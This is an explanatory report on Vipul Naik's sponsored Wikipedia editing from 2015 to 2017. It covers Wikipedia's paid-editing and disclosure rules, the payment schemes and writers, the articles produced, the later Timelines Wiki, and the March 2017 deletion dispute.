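# Vipul Naik's sponsored Wikipedia editing on effective altruism and AI risk

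## Who paid for the articles, and the Wikipedia rules at the time

From April 2015 to March 2017, Vipul Naik, a mathematician and data scientist, paid other people to write and expand articles on the English-language Wikipedia. The subjects included charities, global health, animal welfare, migration, technology companies and some topics tied to existential risk. Naik published whom he paid and how much. In March 2017, Wikipedia editors challenged the arrangement on two public noticeboards, administrators deleted some of the articles, and Naik stopped paying for Wikipedia content.

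Naik was active in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. Many effective altruists consider advanced artificial intelligence an existential risk, meaning one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

### Naik, Rice and the dates

Naik writes in *Key life events* that he finished a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Chicago in December 2013 and later worked as a data scientist and software engineer. He had written reference material himself before he paid anyone else to. He lists Groupprops, a wiki on group theory, among his public projects. Group theory is the area of algebra in which he did his doctoral research. He also keeps the code for a website that tracks public donations and for Wikipedia Views, a site about how many people read Wikipedia pages,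 on the code-hosting site GitHub.

Issa Rice runs the Timelines Wiki, a separate site where some of the work moved after March 2017. While the work was on Wikipedia, Rice was both an adviser and a paid writer. In *Sponsored Wikipedia editing*, Naik credits Rice with helping to set up the first payment arrangement, suggesting pages to create, and advising on a redesign of the scheme for 2016.

Naik first wrote Wikipedia articles himself, unpaid, including timelines of technology companies in 2014. He began paying others with a grant to the writer Alex K. Chen, which ran from 1 April to 31 December 2015 and was based partly on page views. Naik renewed the grant for 2016 and that year began paying Rice and others by the article. He advertised for more writers on the Effective Altruism Forum on 17 April and 16 December 2016. Three months after the second advertisement, the dispute on Wikipedia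 brought what Naik calls an "abrupt end" to the experiment, though much of the text his contractors had written stayed up.

Naik's spending on contract work did not end with the sponsored Wikipedia editing. He reports in *Contract work* that he raised the volume in 2016 and kept it at a comparable level in 2017, so the money mostly seems to have moved to other venues. The work continued through 2020 and beyond, and by December 2021 he had paid about $175,000 in total. That figure covers everything he had commissioned since 2015, not just the Wikipedia articles.

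### What every article had to satisfy

Volunteers write most of Wikipedia's rules and enforce nearly all of them. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, also sets terms of use that all editors must follow. Editors must follow the volunteers' policies and should normally follow their guidelines, but they can ignore essays, which only express the writer's opinion.

Four of the volunteers' rules governed the articles themselves, whoever wrote them and whether or not money had changed hands:

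- **Neutral point of view.** An article sets out the significant published views of its subject, in proportion to their weight in reliable sources, and does not take a side.
- **Verifiability.** Readers must be able to check what they read against a reliable source.
- **No original research.** Editors may not publish their own findings, or combine sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states.
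- **Notability.** A subject normally gets an article only if reliable sources independent of it have covered it in some depth.

A small charity or a young company can have trouble showing notability, since the organisation itself may have written most of the material about it.

Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline applies to editors with a financial or personal tie to the subject of an article or to a paying client. In September 2015, TechCentral.ie summed up the advice to such editors as not editing articles in which they have an interest. A copy of the guideline from April 2024 gives more detail. Editors with a conflict should disclose it and propose changes on the article's discussion page, called the talk page, where someone without a tie can judge them. They should send new articles through Articles for Creation, where volunteers review drafts before publication. The guideline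 "strongly" discourages direct editing but does not ban it. A paid writer who disclosed the payment and then created an article directly was going against advice, but that alone did not breach the Foundation's terms.

The guideline also distinguishes a conflict of interest from bias. Saying that an editor has a conflict describes the editor's situation and doesn't judge their honesty or state of mind. A contractor of Naik's could therefore have a conflict even when writing a neutral page about a charity, while a volunteer enthusiast with no connection to that charity could write a promotional article without having one.

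### Three failed proposals and a change to the terms of use

The disclosure rule that applied to Naik's contractors was less than a year old when he made his first grant. It came out of a scandal over Wiki-PR, an American company that had created, edited or maintained several thousand articles for paying clients through a network of concealed accounts. Wikipedia's volunteers exposed the company in October 2013. The Wikimedia Foundation's lawyers sent it a cease-and-desist letter that November, and in January 2014 the company complained that the Foundation had painted it as an "evil entity", according to coverage collected in *Articles tagged* from The Signpost, the Wikipedia community's newspaper.

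In November 2013, editors debated three proposals to restrict paid editing: "No paid advocacy", "Paid editing policy proposal" and "Conflict of interest limit". Wikipedia's essay on commercial editing lists all three as rejected. "Conflict of interest limit" began by describing the encyclopedia as a public good. On its talk page, an editor called First Light objected that enforcement of this kind went against Wikipedia's "basic philosophy of focusing on the edits and not the editor", and that the neutrality policy already did the job well. A supporter replied that firms such as Wiki-PR were using a public good for private gain, that no policy forbade it, and that each new scandal damaged Wikipedia's credibility. Editors still disagreed over whether to judge the text or the arrangement behind it when Naik's payments came up for discussion.

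The Foundation then acted through its own terms. Its case against Wiki-PR had rested on an older clause about false statements and impersonation, which did not mention payment. In June 2014 it added a section headed "Paid contributions without disclosure", which took effect at once. The Register (2014) printed the core of it: "you must disclose your employer, client, and affiliation" for any contribution that earns, or that the writer expects to earn, compensation. The writer had to do so in at least one of three places:

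- a statement on the writer's user page, the page about an editor that goes with each account;
- a statement on the talk page accompanying the paid contribution;
- a statement in the edit summary, the short note an editor attaches to a change.

Disclosure in any one of the three places was enough, but all three are on Wikipedia, so a record on an outside website, however detailed, did not meet the requirement by itself. The clause did not require anyone to disclose the amount paid or the terms of a deal. English Wikipedia had the same rule as its own policy. According to The Signpost's *Two policies in conflict?* (2016), the wording midway through Naik's scheme required paid editors to disclose who was paying them, who the client was, and "any other relevant role or relationship".

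In the later copy of the conflict of interest guideline, the "employer" is whoever pays the editor, such as a public relations firm, and the "client" is the party on whose behalf the editor is paid, usually the subject of the article. They can be the same. Naik had no outside client, so his contractors mainly needed to disclose that he was paying them. By April 2024 the guideline also called for a visible list of paid contributions on the editor's user page, with links to any outside accounts through which the editor found paid work. Neither was in the 2014 clause, so it would be unfair to hold his contractors to them.

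Editors complained from the start that the clause was too broad. The ed17 (2014), in *With paid advocacy in its sights, the Wikimedia Foundation amends their terms*, distinguished paid advocacy, where someone takes money to promote a subject, from paid editing, where someone takes money to edit at all. The clause covered both. Andy Mabbett, an editor who gave Wikipedia training, pointed out that he would now have to make a declaration if he fixed a trainee's formatting during a paid session, or even if his hosts gave him lunch. Luis Villa, the Foundation's deputy general counsel, answered that the terms were not meant to catch occasional good-faith mistakes. The ed17 concluded that the Foundation would have to enforce the clause selectively. Individual projects could adopt a different disclosure policy if their editors agreed on one, and users of Wikimedia Commons, the shared image library,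 were already voting to require no disclosure.

The rule had a good deal of support. In the comments under that report, the editor Smallbones said that 1,103 people in the month-long consultation had favoured mandatory disclosure and 286 had opposed it, about four to one. Another commenter, PierreSelim, doubted that the voters represented all of Wikimedia's communities and thought the amendment had been made for the English Wikipedia. That may be right, but Naik's contractors were working on the English Wikipedia.

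Another complaint in the same thread was that disclosure informs editors but not readers. The commenter, Andreas, cited a Munich court ruling, which the guideline dates to 2012. The court had rejected a company's defence that it had declared its interest on a talk page, because the average reader does not look there. Another editor replied that anyone can open the talk page and the page history, and that readers do not want the article itself cluttered with notices. I think Andreas was right that few readers check those pages, but the clause did not require any disclosure beyond them.

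Enforcement was weak as well. In July 2016 The Signpost called disclosure "a rule often broken" and said it conflicted with the ban on outing, or revealing an editor's real-life identity. On 27 June 2016 GorillaWarfare, a member of Wikipedia's elected Arbitration Committee, had blocked Jytdog, a long-standing editor who worked on conflicts of interest, and gave outing as the reason. An editor who tried to prove a suspected hidden payment therefore took some risk. With Naik there was much less to uncover, because he had put the names and payments online himself.

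### Who pays, and on whose behalf

The terms of use forbade undisclosed paid editing, whatever the quality of the writing. Volunteers could block the accounts involved, and sometimes blocked many at once. By 1 September 2015, five months after Naik's first grant began, they had blocked 381 accounts for undisclosed paid advocacy in a case known as Orangemoody, after the first account they had identified.

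An editor who disclosed being paid by the subject of an article did not break the terms, but met suspicion and was often advised to stay away from the article. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Terms of use/FAQ on paid contributions without disclosure* describes paid promotion of companies, products and services as "strongly discouraged or banned" on most, if not all, of its projects. This is because editors with a conflict of interest, according to the guideline, tend to leave out unflattering facts and rely on the subject's own publications, and volunteers then have to spend time checking the paid work.

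Editors paid by a third party with no stake in the subject had the same duty to disclose, since the clause applied to any compensation, but the other rules were looser and less clear. The Next Web (2015) reported Wikimedia's position that not all paid editing broke its policies, with museum and university staff who edited under a declared affiliation as examples. Wikipedia's essay on commercial editing describes some paid editing as free of any conflict of interest, including work by paid translators of articles and by experts whom the Google Foundation hired to review medical articles. The essay is not a rule, however, and under the April 2024 guideline being paid to contribute is itself a financial conflict. All of Naik's contractors had a conflict by that guideline, whereas by the essay it depended on whether Naik had a stake in what they wrote about.

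Naik may have had a conflict of interest, because he was active in a movement with favoured charities and causes, and some of the articles were about those. As far as his own account goes, no charity was paying him to commission an article, and no one has identified any benefit to him from an article on the history of Uber. Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline warns people involved in campaigns that what insiders regard as "getting the word out" may look like promotion to everyone else. It leaves the question of how close a relationship must be to count to common sense, so in practice editors argue about it case by case.

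Wikipedia also had a page for payments of this kind, called the reward board. Users there offer money, goods, a favour in return or a barnstar (a badge that editors award one another) for a specific task. Any money goes directly from one editor to the other, without involving the Foundation. In January 2025, for example, one editor set aside $1,500 and offered at least $150 for each major article on Korea that someone brought up to "good article" standard, a grade that volunteers award after a review. Naik was doing something close to this. Under the guideline, the board is an acceptable form of paid editing if the people using it are open and neutral.

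Offers on the board are usually for improving existing articles, while Naik often wanted new ones. The board is also on Wikipedia, where any editor can see an offer and object before the work starts. In August 2025, a representative of Pigment, a French software company, offered £300 there for help with an article about the firm. Within hours, an experienced editor had questioned whether the company was notable, decided that it was, and written a draft for free. Naik instead advertised for writers on Facebook and the Effective Altruism Forum, and settled terms with them outside Wikipedia.

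## How writers were recruited, paid and disclosed

Naik's first arrangement, part of what he called an Experimental Content Creation Grant, paid Alex K. Chen mainly for page views. From April to December 2015, Chen earned $1 for every 1,000 views of Wikipedia pages he had created before 2015, and $1 for every 500 views of pages he created that year. Naik would add a one-off payment, normally $25, for a page he had requested or approved, if Chen's version met his standard for quality and completeness. Naik describes the grant as his first attempt at funding open-ended, long-term writing, and says it fitted his belief in paying for performance while staying flexible about the specifics.

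At the rate for new pages, 12,500 views earned as much as the $25 fee. A page on a popular subject could get more views than that even if Naik did not want it or thought it was poor. Chen had already written the older pages, so paying him for them could at most encourage him to maintain them.

Naik suggested many pages, but Chen mostly created others closer to his own interests. These were often too short or incomplete to earn the fee, though Chen still earned money from their page views. Naik lists one $25 payment, for an article on the entrepreneur Parker Conrad that he had not approved in advance but found detailed enough.

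### Bounties and a weekly quota

Naik then tried a shorter list of pages at higher prices, each with a deadline. If Chen missed the deadline or fell short of the standard, he got nothing, unless they agreed on more time for less money. Chen earned the full $60 for "Timeline of Reddit", which covered a subject he already knew and liked. "Timeline of Uber" also started at $60, but Chen missed the deadline. Naik extended it twice, lowering the price each time, and Chen received $35.

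A fixed price removed much of the advantage of choosing a popular subject. Naik could offer $60 for an article that few people would ever look up, and the writer would know the fee in advance. Naik could also withhold the money if the article was poor, which he could not do with payments for views.

When Naik renewed the grant for 2016, he kept the page-view payments but cut them for older work. Chen now earned $1 per 2,000 views of pages from before 2015, $1 per 800 views of pages from 2015, and $1 per 500 views of pages from 2016.

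| When Chen created the page | Rate per 1,000 views in 2015 | Rate per 1,000 views in 2016 | Pay for 100,000 views in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $50 |
| During 2015 | $2.00 | $1.25 | $125 |
| During 2016 | n/a | $2.00 | $200 |

The rate for pages that Chen wrote in 2015 therefore fell by more than a third on 1 January 2016. The rate for new pages did not change, so he could still make money from subjects he chose, but he had to keep writing new pages to earn the top rate. Naik says he wanted to shift the focus towards pages that he, rather than Chen, had chosen and priced.

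After consulting Rice, Naik also replaced the separate deadlines with a standing list of articles and a running quota. By each Sunday, Chen had to have finished at least as many articles as weeks had passed in 2016, minus an offset. With an offset of three, for example, he would have needed seven articles by the end of the tenth week. Chen could choose articles from the list and work ahead, and Naik could count on a steady supply. Naik kept the right to change the price of any article Chen had not started. He said he would rarely remove an article or cut its price on a whim, though he might drop one if somebody else created it or the topic became less important. He thought the new system had benefited them both.

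Naik also tried simpler terms that year, a price per article, with Rice and a friend of Rice's.

### Two advertisements

By the spring of 2016 Naik had more money for the project than writers to spend it on. He said so in *Looking for Wikipedia article writers*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 17 April, and listed the topics he wanted covered, with global health first. He offered migration law and statistics to people more interested in policy, and recommended animal welfare only to people who already followed the subject, because he knew too little about it to guide them well. Articles on individual organisations paid less but took less time. He would fund one on any recipient of a grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, or on any organisation that the charity evaluator GiveWell or the giving-pledge group Giving What We Can had considered.

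Naik was interested in global health partly because of where donors' money went. Three of GiveWell's four top charities worked in the field and had received more than $50 million in 2015, yet he could find little short, readable material on its history. He also wanted to understand how global health had gone from a "cutting-edge weird idea" to the safe choice for philanthropists, in case animal welfare or existential risk could make the same shift. Migration was a personal priority, and he said that having other people gather the scattered material would help his own research.

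The post soon brought in two new writers, both of whom had published work by 25 April. Sebastian Sanchez, a friend of Naik's who had learned of the project through the post, had written a timeline of cholera and translated the article "Pain in animals" into Spanish. Jesse Clifton had written a timeline of animal welfare and rights at Naik's suggestion. That summer Rice's friend used a Facebook post by Naik to recruit a group of high-school students, who did not continue into the autumn.

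Some Forum readers disliked paying altruists at all. One asked why Naik was offering money for a "2 hour project" when volunteers had written Wikipedia's 35 million articles for free. Naik replied that many of the articles took much longer than that, and that newcomers had to take on several before learning the job was worth the effort. He also valued reliability, and said that money helped settle disagreements about what was worth working on, because someone who did not fully share his goals might still do the work for pay. His experience with Chen supports this, at least for payments tied to a particular article.

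In his second advertisement, on 16 December 2016, Naik asked specifically for people to work on global health. The work he offered ranged from small additions to existing timelines to several hours a week of research on new ones. He encouraged people to accept payment even if they did not need it, because he thought it helped set discipline and expectations, and offered to send the money to a charity if they preferred. He recruited no new writers this time.

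### Choosing, drafting and checking

Naik set the broad direction, but the writers chose many of the subjects. Clifton chose many of the countries and regions whose animal welfare he covered, and Rice chose many of his topics in global health and poverty. While working on the timelines of global health and malaria, the writers also found organisations and programmes that had no article, and Naik added subjects of this kind to a public pool for others to take up.

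New writers drafted pages in user space, an area attached to an editor's account and separate from the encyclopedia itself. Once a draft was good enough, they moved it into main space, where Wikipedia's articles are. If a writer gave up, somebody else could finish the draft. Rice had almost no experience editing Wikipedia when he started. In a comment under *Looking for Wikipedia article writers*, he recalled that Naik had taught him to start in user space and give enough citations, helped him find sources on each new topic, and reviewed his pages before publication. Rice later gave other paid writers feedback on their pages and wrote a memo for newcomers.

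A draft could thus get a second reading, but only from Naik or someone he was paying. Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline recommends Articles for Creation, where a volunteer with no financial tie to Naik would have reviewed the draft.

The articles Naik wanted also required care under Wikipedia's ban on original research. He described the work as a "complex synthesis" of information scattered across many sources, and maintained that it followed the rule. Editors can usually collect dated events from different sources, but they can't draw new conclusions from them. For instance, Naik noticed that many events in the global health timeline fell around 2000. He did not know whether this was a real pattern or a result of which events his writers had picked, and he accepted that he could not point it out in the article.

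### What the writers said

Rice called working for Naik "generally positive and enjoyable". He valued learning about taxation, immigration and global health while earning money, but was still unsure whether writing for Wikipedia did more good than other things he could be doing. He also thought Naik might know less about some of the newer topics on the list.

Clifton agreed with Rice's praise. He had learned a great deal about the animal welfare and rights movement, expected this knowledge to inform his activism, and had already used it in conversations with other activists about what works. Naik was therefore paying a committed activist to write about the activist's own movement, though having a cause does not disqualify anyone from writing about it on Wikipedia.

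Sanchez's work grew from a part-time job into a full-time one. He lived in a remote town in Argentina, where he said such intellectual work would otherwise have been "unthinkable". He thought the articles were useful and noted that outside editors had continued to expand many of them.

Rice, Clifton and Sanchez posted their comments publicly under their employer's advertisement, so the comments are weak evidence about any drawbacks of the job but better evidence of why people took it. Rice and Clifton wanted to learn about causes they cared about, and Sanchez had few comparable jobs nearby.

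### What Naik spent

In 2016 Naik spent a little over $4,500 on health content and a little over $2,500 on animal welfare, much of the latter on Clifton's Wikipedia work. Those figures exclude migration, technology companies and everything else he funded. The work started in earnest only in late April, so health spending averaged about $560 a month.

For 2017, Naik planned to spend between $5,000 and $15,000 on health content, much of which would go on Wikipedia. He expected at least $5,000 of this to go to his existing writers, or about $10,000 if all went well, which left at least $5,000 for new people. He could afford to fund the work alone for the time being, but he invited others to share the cost because he thought co-funders would make the project more credible and accountable.

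Naik does not say how much of his $175,000 total went to the Wikipedia articles, so their overall cost is unclear.

### From price lists to a public portal

Naik's disclosure outside Wikipedia became more complete as the project grew. In *Looking for Wikipedia article writers* he linked to four lists of the pages he had assigned, with a price for each. The lists showed roughly what he was paying, but not what each writer earned in total. Naik acknowledged in the post that some writers also received money for page views or for being generally available.

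On 20 May 2016, Naik added links to GitHub pages for his four main writers, Chen, Clifton, Rice and Sanchez. He used these pages to track each writer's edits and what he owed for them, so readers could match payments to work.

By December 2016 Naik had a contract work portal, a public website that collects the records. Each entry lists the worker, payer, amount, completion date, topic and venue (the site or project the work was for), so readers can pick out the Wikipedia work. The entries can be detailed. On the page *Contract work related to topic Data for Vipul Naik*, an entry from July 2017 records $300 to Rice for about five and a half days of programming on the donations website, with links to the code. Another records $22.50 for three hours of research at $7.50 an hour. Its completion date is May 2020, but according to a note, Rice did most of the work in September 2018, so completion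 dates don't always show when the work was done.

Probably few paid editors have published as much about their earnings. But a volunteer who came across one of the articles on Wikipedia would not have seen this information without knowing where to look. The article's history shows account names, which may differ from the names in Naik's records. For example, Chen edited as Simfish, as Naik states on his website.

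An experienced Wikipedia editor, commenting on the April advertisement, asked how Naik kept his offers of payment within the guidelines on conflict of interest and neutrality. The editor also asked whether he had considered Wikipedia's reward board, which might attract people less connected to the subjects. Naik answered that payment in itself caused no additional problems. He said he was paying for articles he might have written himself if he had had the time, and that in almost all cases neither he nor the writer had any conflict of interest with the content. He conceded that people could question whether some subjects were notable or some claims verifiable, but did not think payment made this worse. He preferred to work closely with "sufficiently value-aligned" people rather than rely on Wikipedia's existing arrangements.

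Naik did not mention the disclosure rule, which applied even to writers with no stake in the subject, in his reply or in his later history of the project. In the history, he links to his records and the writers' lists but does not say when the contractors posted any notices on their user pages or the articles' talk pages.

Naik's Wikipedia user page also had a table of sponsored articles, so at least part of the record was on Wikipedia itself. An editor who suspected that Naik had sponsored an article could check the table, but someone looking at an article by Sanchez would first have had to learn that Naik was paying him.

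## What the contractors wrote, on Wikipedia and afterwards

*Contract work (all tasks) for Vipul Naik*, on Naik's portal, gives a total of $13,947 for the sponsored articles, under the heading of Wikipedia page creation. Of this, $11,404 was for 2016. The total is about 8 percent of all his spending on contract work by the end of 2021.

Naik and his writers name 26 of the articles in his two advertisements, the comments under them and his history of the project. One of these articles is a translation for the Spanish Wikipedia.

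| Subject | Articles named | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Health and medicine | 17 | Timelines of global health, deworming, malaria, cholera, plague, influenza, senescence research and healthcare in China; three articles on general concepts; six on organisations, programmes and publications |
| Technology companies | 5 | Timelines of Reddit, Uber, Instagram and LinkedIn; Parker Conrad |
| Animal welfare | 3 | Timeline of animal welfare and rights; The Humane League; "Pain in animals" in Spanish |
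| Effective altruist funders | 1 | Open Philanthropy Project |
| Migration and taxation | 0 | Rice worked on both, but names no articles |
| AI risk | 0 | |

The real number of articles was higher. For example, the count excludes Clifton's articles on animal welfare in particular countries and regions, because Naik mentions them only as a group. The sample also leans towards subjects that effective altruists care about. Naik said in *Looking for Wikipedia article writers* that he had limited the post to topics likely to interest the Forum's readers, and that his lists were much broader.

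AI risk was at most a small part of the sponsored work on Wikipedia. Many of those readers considered it one of the most important problems in the world, so Naik had good reason to mention articles about it if he had paid for many, but he mentioned none. He sought writers on global health, migration, animal welfare and individual organisations, and brought up existential risk only as a field that might learn from the history of global health. Of the 26 articles, the closest to AI is one that Rice created and Naik paid for, on the Open Philanthropy Project. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, that funder made AI safety a focus area in 2016, but it gave money to many other causes too.

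### Naik's own articles

Naik wrote a good deal himself, alongside the contractors. In April 2016 he said he had "been responsible for creating" the articles on three of GiveWell's four top charities and three of its standout charities, a second tier of recommendations, as well as many other articles. He didn't say which of these he had written and which he had paid for, but he said he had created the article on Good Ventures, a foundation that worked closely with GiveWell.

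Some articles combined paid and unpaid work. Naik paid for the creation of the article on The Humane League, an animal charity, and then expanded it himself. The GiveWell article was also sponsored, but Rice did not write it from scratch. According to Naik's table of sponsored articles, Rice mainly updated figures and added references.

Naik's unpaid editing included the article on effective altruism, his own movement. In *April 2015 in review*, Naik (2015) says he had noticed a sharp rise in the article's readership, which he attributed to Peter Singer's new book *The Most Good You Can Do*, and so decided to finish a revamp he had long planned. The disclosure rule did not apply to unpaid work, but a critic could have raised the same worry about his closeness to the subject as with the sponsored articles.

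He also made large changes to the article on the H-1B visa, which lets American employers hire skilled foreign workers, using what he had learned while creating other pages on migration to the United States. A month later, in *May 2015 in review*, Naik (2015) described some of his migration editing as "indirect preparation" for future blog posts about open borders. He favoured freer migration, but Wikipedia's rules do not prohibit editing for this purpose if the articles stay neutral.

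### From one timeline to many articles

Naik liked timeline articles because they quickly gave him a sense of how a company's products, users, finances and competitors had changed. He wanted the same for global health. He had trouble remembering even basic facts, such as how the burden of malaria compared with that of tuberculosis or cholera, or how some countries had eliminated malaria. Some of these questions were easy to answer once he thought to ask them, but he knew of no single place to look.

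Rice had written the first version of "Timeline of global health" by mid-April 2016. Sanchez, Naik and another contributor, Amy Zhang, later expanded it, though Naik still thought it had too little on the years before 1800. The article contained red links, which point to Wikipedia articles that do not exist yet, and Naik offered to pay people to write those articles.

The first offshoot was a timeline of deworming, the treatment of people for parasitic worms, which Rice was just starting on 17 April and had published by 25 April. Sanchez took on the histories of individual diseases. Rice followed up what he had found while working on the first timeline by writing articles on the "child survival revolution", a campaign against child deaths that began in the 1980s, and on health systems strengthening.

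The programmes that got articles in this way included the Rockefeller Sanitary Commission, which fought hookworm in the American South; the Global Polio Eradication Initiative; and the 3 by 5 Initiative, a plan to get three million people onto HIV treatment by 2005. Naik doesn't say who wrote each of these. Reading about particular organisations sometimes led to articles on broader topics. For example, Rice and Naik kept coming across the term "priority-setting", meaning how health planners decide what to fund first, and Rice wrote an article on it.

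A few people worked from Naik's list for free. Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman, both active in effective altruism, held a "Research Wikiathon" at which volunteers updated the deworming timeline and wrote an article on privacy impact assessments. They also began research for articles on the Scientific Charity Movement and food frequency questionnaires but did not finish them. The unfinished articles fit Naik's view that payment makes work more reliable, though one event is weak evidence.

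The health articles seem to me the best argument for the scheme. Their subjects have a large literature unconnected to Naik, and few readers would think a timeline of cholera was promotional. The articles on organisations were riskier, and they included Naik's one prominent failure before 2017.

### The deleted article on Animal Charity Evaluators

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) assesses animal charities and recommends a few to donors, much as GiveWell does with charities that help people. Naik wrote the Wikipedia article about ACE himself, without a contractor, and editors deleted it after a discussion. Because he also reviewed his contractors' drafts, the deletion is relevant to the standard he applied to their work.

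A commenter affiliated with ACE wrote under his April 2016 advertisement that editors had removed the article partly because it was "too positive", and that the conflict-of-interest policy had kept people with ties to the group from adding substantial criticism. The commenter advised against trying again without a criticism section citing several different sources. The commenter also pointed to the article on 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice to effective altruists. That article had also gone through a deletion discussion and, in the commenter's view, had survived "by being much less positive".

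The other explanation, apparently Naik's, was that the article described ACE well but independent publications had not written enough about ACE. He offered to add any criticism people sent him and then consider whether to try again. He also said his first draft had included everything he could find about the group.

A shortage of coverage is the likelier cause. Wikipedia's notability test concerns the sources that exist on a subject, whereas editors can usually fix a flattering tone by rewriting the text. A criticism section would have helped only if it cited independent publications, which would have counted towards notability anyway. The survival of the 80,000 Hours article doesn't show that tone was the cause, because writers need critical sources to make an article less positive. That article may have survived because more had been written about its subject.

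The two faults are also connected, because if most of the material about a charity comes from the charity, a careful summary of it will tend to sound favourable. Naik thought that Wikipedia articles often gave a more neutral and informative overview than an organisation's own website. That may well be true, but Wikipedia's own standard is higher. The conflict-of-interest rule need not have kept criticism out, since the commenter could have proposed it on the talk page.

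### What stayed on Wikipedia

As a result of the dispute in March 2017, administrators deleted the GiveWell article and some of the company timelines without prior discussion. Much of the rest survived, as Naik writes in his history of the project, and the health timelines seem to have done well. The article on the Open Philanthropy Project also survived. Later versions cover its separation from GiveWell in 2017 and changes in its grantmaking since 2021, so other editors have continued to update it. Naik had expected improvements by outsiders to be "relatively rare".

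### The Timelines Wiki

In December 2016 Naik suggested using blog and Facebook posts for any of his contractors' findings that did not meet Wikipedia's rules on notability, verifiability or original research. Rice's Timelines Wiki offered a more permanent place for them. One of its early pages, Rice's *Timeline of global health* (2017), is a copy of the Wikipedia article and is dated 13 March 2017, the month of the dispute. A notice on the page credits the English Wikipedia and records that the original still exists.

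The money followed. These are the amounts that Naik records on the portal for each kind of work:

| Year | New Wikipedia pages | New Timelines Wiki pages | Updates to Timelines Wiki pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $965 | $0 | $0 |
| 2016 | $11,404 | $0 | $0 |
| 2017 | $1,578 | $7,866 | $436 |
| 2018 | $0 | $13,531 | $510 |
| 2019 | $0 | $10,784 | $1,637 |
| 2020 | $0 | $3,979 | $3,652 |

By the end of 2020 Naik had committed $36,160 to new pages on the Timelines Wiki, more than two and a half times what he had paid for new pages on Wikipedia. Rice and Sanchez were still his main active workers in December 2021. Naik wrote in a LinkedIn recommendation that he had paid Rice more than $40,000 over two years, a sum that also covered programming and data entry.

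AI risk became a regular subject only after the move. Rice's *Timeline of AI safety* is dated 25 July 2017, four months after the dispute. Rice also wrote the first version of *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, about a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Its references show that someone was collecting sources for it in the same week. That page links to similar timelines of OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which makes six timelines on AI safety and the organisations around it.

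The page on the Berkeley centre also links to information about its funding, so a reader can learn from the page itself that the writer may have been paid. This was harder to learn from the Wikipedia articles.

Writers on the Timelines Wiki have much more freedom to draw conclusions. Its version of the global health timeline opens with a section called "Big picture", which divides the period before the Second World War into three broad trends. A Wikipedia editor would need a source that had already made that division. On the Timelines Wiki, Naik could have discussed the cluster of events around 2000 that he had kept out of the Wikipedia article.

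The AI safety timeline goes further and splits the field's history into five periods, from one of "fictional portrayals only", up to 1950, to an "explosion of AI in the public consciousness" from late 2022. It says, without citing a source, that 2015 "appears to be the last year" in which the investor Peter Thiel donated to the field. It also explains, in the first person, that it includes most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, the launch of each organisation where it could be dated, and, after 2000, commentary that changed the conversation "in specific communities". Wikipedia's editors would probably have objected to that last criterion, because a debate can matter a great deal to a small community without receiving any outside coverage.

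The timelines are also more detailed than Wikipedia articles. The AI safety timeline has a separate row for each of three "AI box" experiments, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* includes the first email sent, in February 2000, to a mailing list about superintelligent AI. Such an entry might help someone researching MIRI's origins, but it would have been hard to justify in a general encyclopedia.

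The wiki's writers can also rely on an organisation's own account of itself. The Timelines Wiki has detailed coverage of ACE, whose Wikipedia article Naik had lost, including an entry on the launch of ACE's research fund that cites only the fund's own website. For GiveWell's 2015 recommendations, the writers cited GiveWell's blog and a book by Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson. Such a history can be accurate and useful, but it tends to leave out whatever the organisation preferred not to publish.

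Leaving Wikipedia also meant losing the volunteers who help keep its pages up to date. Naik's spending on updates rose every year from 2017 to 2021, when it overtook his spending on new pages ($5,099 compared with $4,640). In 2022, spending on updates fell to $312. The AI safety timeline now carries a warning that its focused coverage stops in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that it probably misses important later events.

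## The March 2017 dispute and the argument over paid editing

In April 2016, a reader commenting under *Looking for Wikipedia article writers* asked how Naik kept his scheme within the rules on conflicts of interest and neutrality. This became the central question in the dispute eleven months later.

Naik replied that payment added no problem, because he was not hiring people to write anything that a conflict of interest would have kept him from writing himself. This addresses the concern that he was using contractors to get around conflict-of-interest advice, as a company does when it hires a freelancer to write an article it has been advised not to edit. But a contractor working to Naik's instructions was only as independent as Naik was. If he was too close to GiveWell to write about it neutrally, paying Rice to do it would not have helped. Naik also claimed to be free of conflicts only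 in "almost all cases", and he did not list the exceptions.

His reply also leaves out scale. Volunteers pick subjects they care about, and other editors rarely mind, partly because one person can write only a limited amount. In 2016 Naik spent more than $11,000 on new articles, so his interests shaped far more of the encyclopedia than he could have written himself in his spare time.

### What happened in March 2017

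The dispute reached two Wikipedia noticeboards, public pages where editors report problems, one for conflicts of interest and the other for incidents that may need an administrator. Naik links to both discussions in his history of the project but says only that the sponsored editing "created controversy in the Wikipedia community" and came to an end. He does not say who complained, how he and his writers responded, or whether administrators blocked anyone. He may have stopped because editors told him to, or because he no longer thought it worth the trouble.

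Even people in effective altruism struggled to find out what had happened. When one of them said so on the Forum some years later, Naik recommended an archived article from a small wiki that had since closed. He thought it covered the incident reasonably well but warned that the site's politics might put some readers off.

Part of the dispute was over deleted articles. Wikipedia editors normally discuss whether to delete an article before an administrator acts. Administrators can skip that discussion, through what is called speedy deletion, only on listed grounds. One of these, G11, covers unambiguous advertising or promotion. An editor who thinks an administrator got it wrong can open a deletion review and ask other editors to overturn the decision.

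### GiveWell

By 9 March the administrator JzG had deleted the GiveWell article under G11. Charles Stewart, who requested a review that evening, summarised JzG's reasons in Wikipedia's deletion review log, *Deletion review/Log/2017 March* (2017): editors with a conflict of interest had done substantial work on the article, and some of the language read as puffery. According to Stewart, JzG accepted that Wikipedia should have an article on GiveWell but seemed to think it would be better to start from scratch.

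Other people on JzG's talk page wanted to repair the old version because much of it was worth saving. Stewart agreed. Many other articles linked to the page, and he thought a flawed article with a warning about its slant was better than none.

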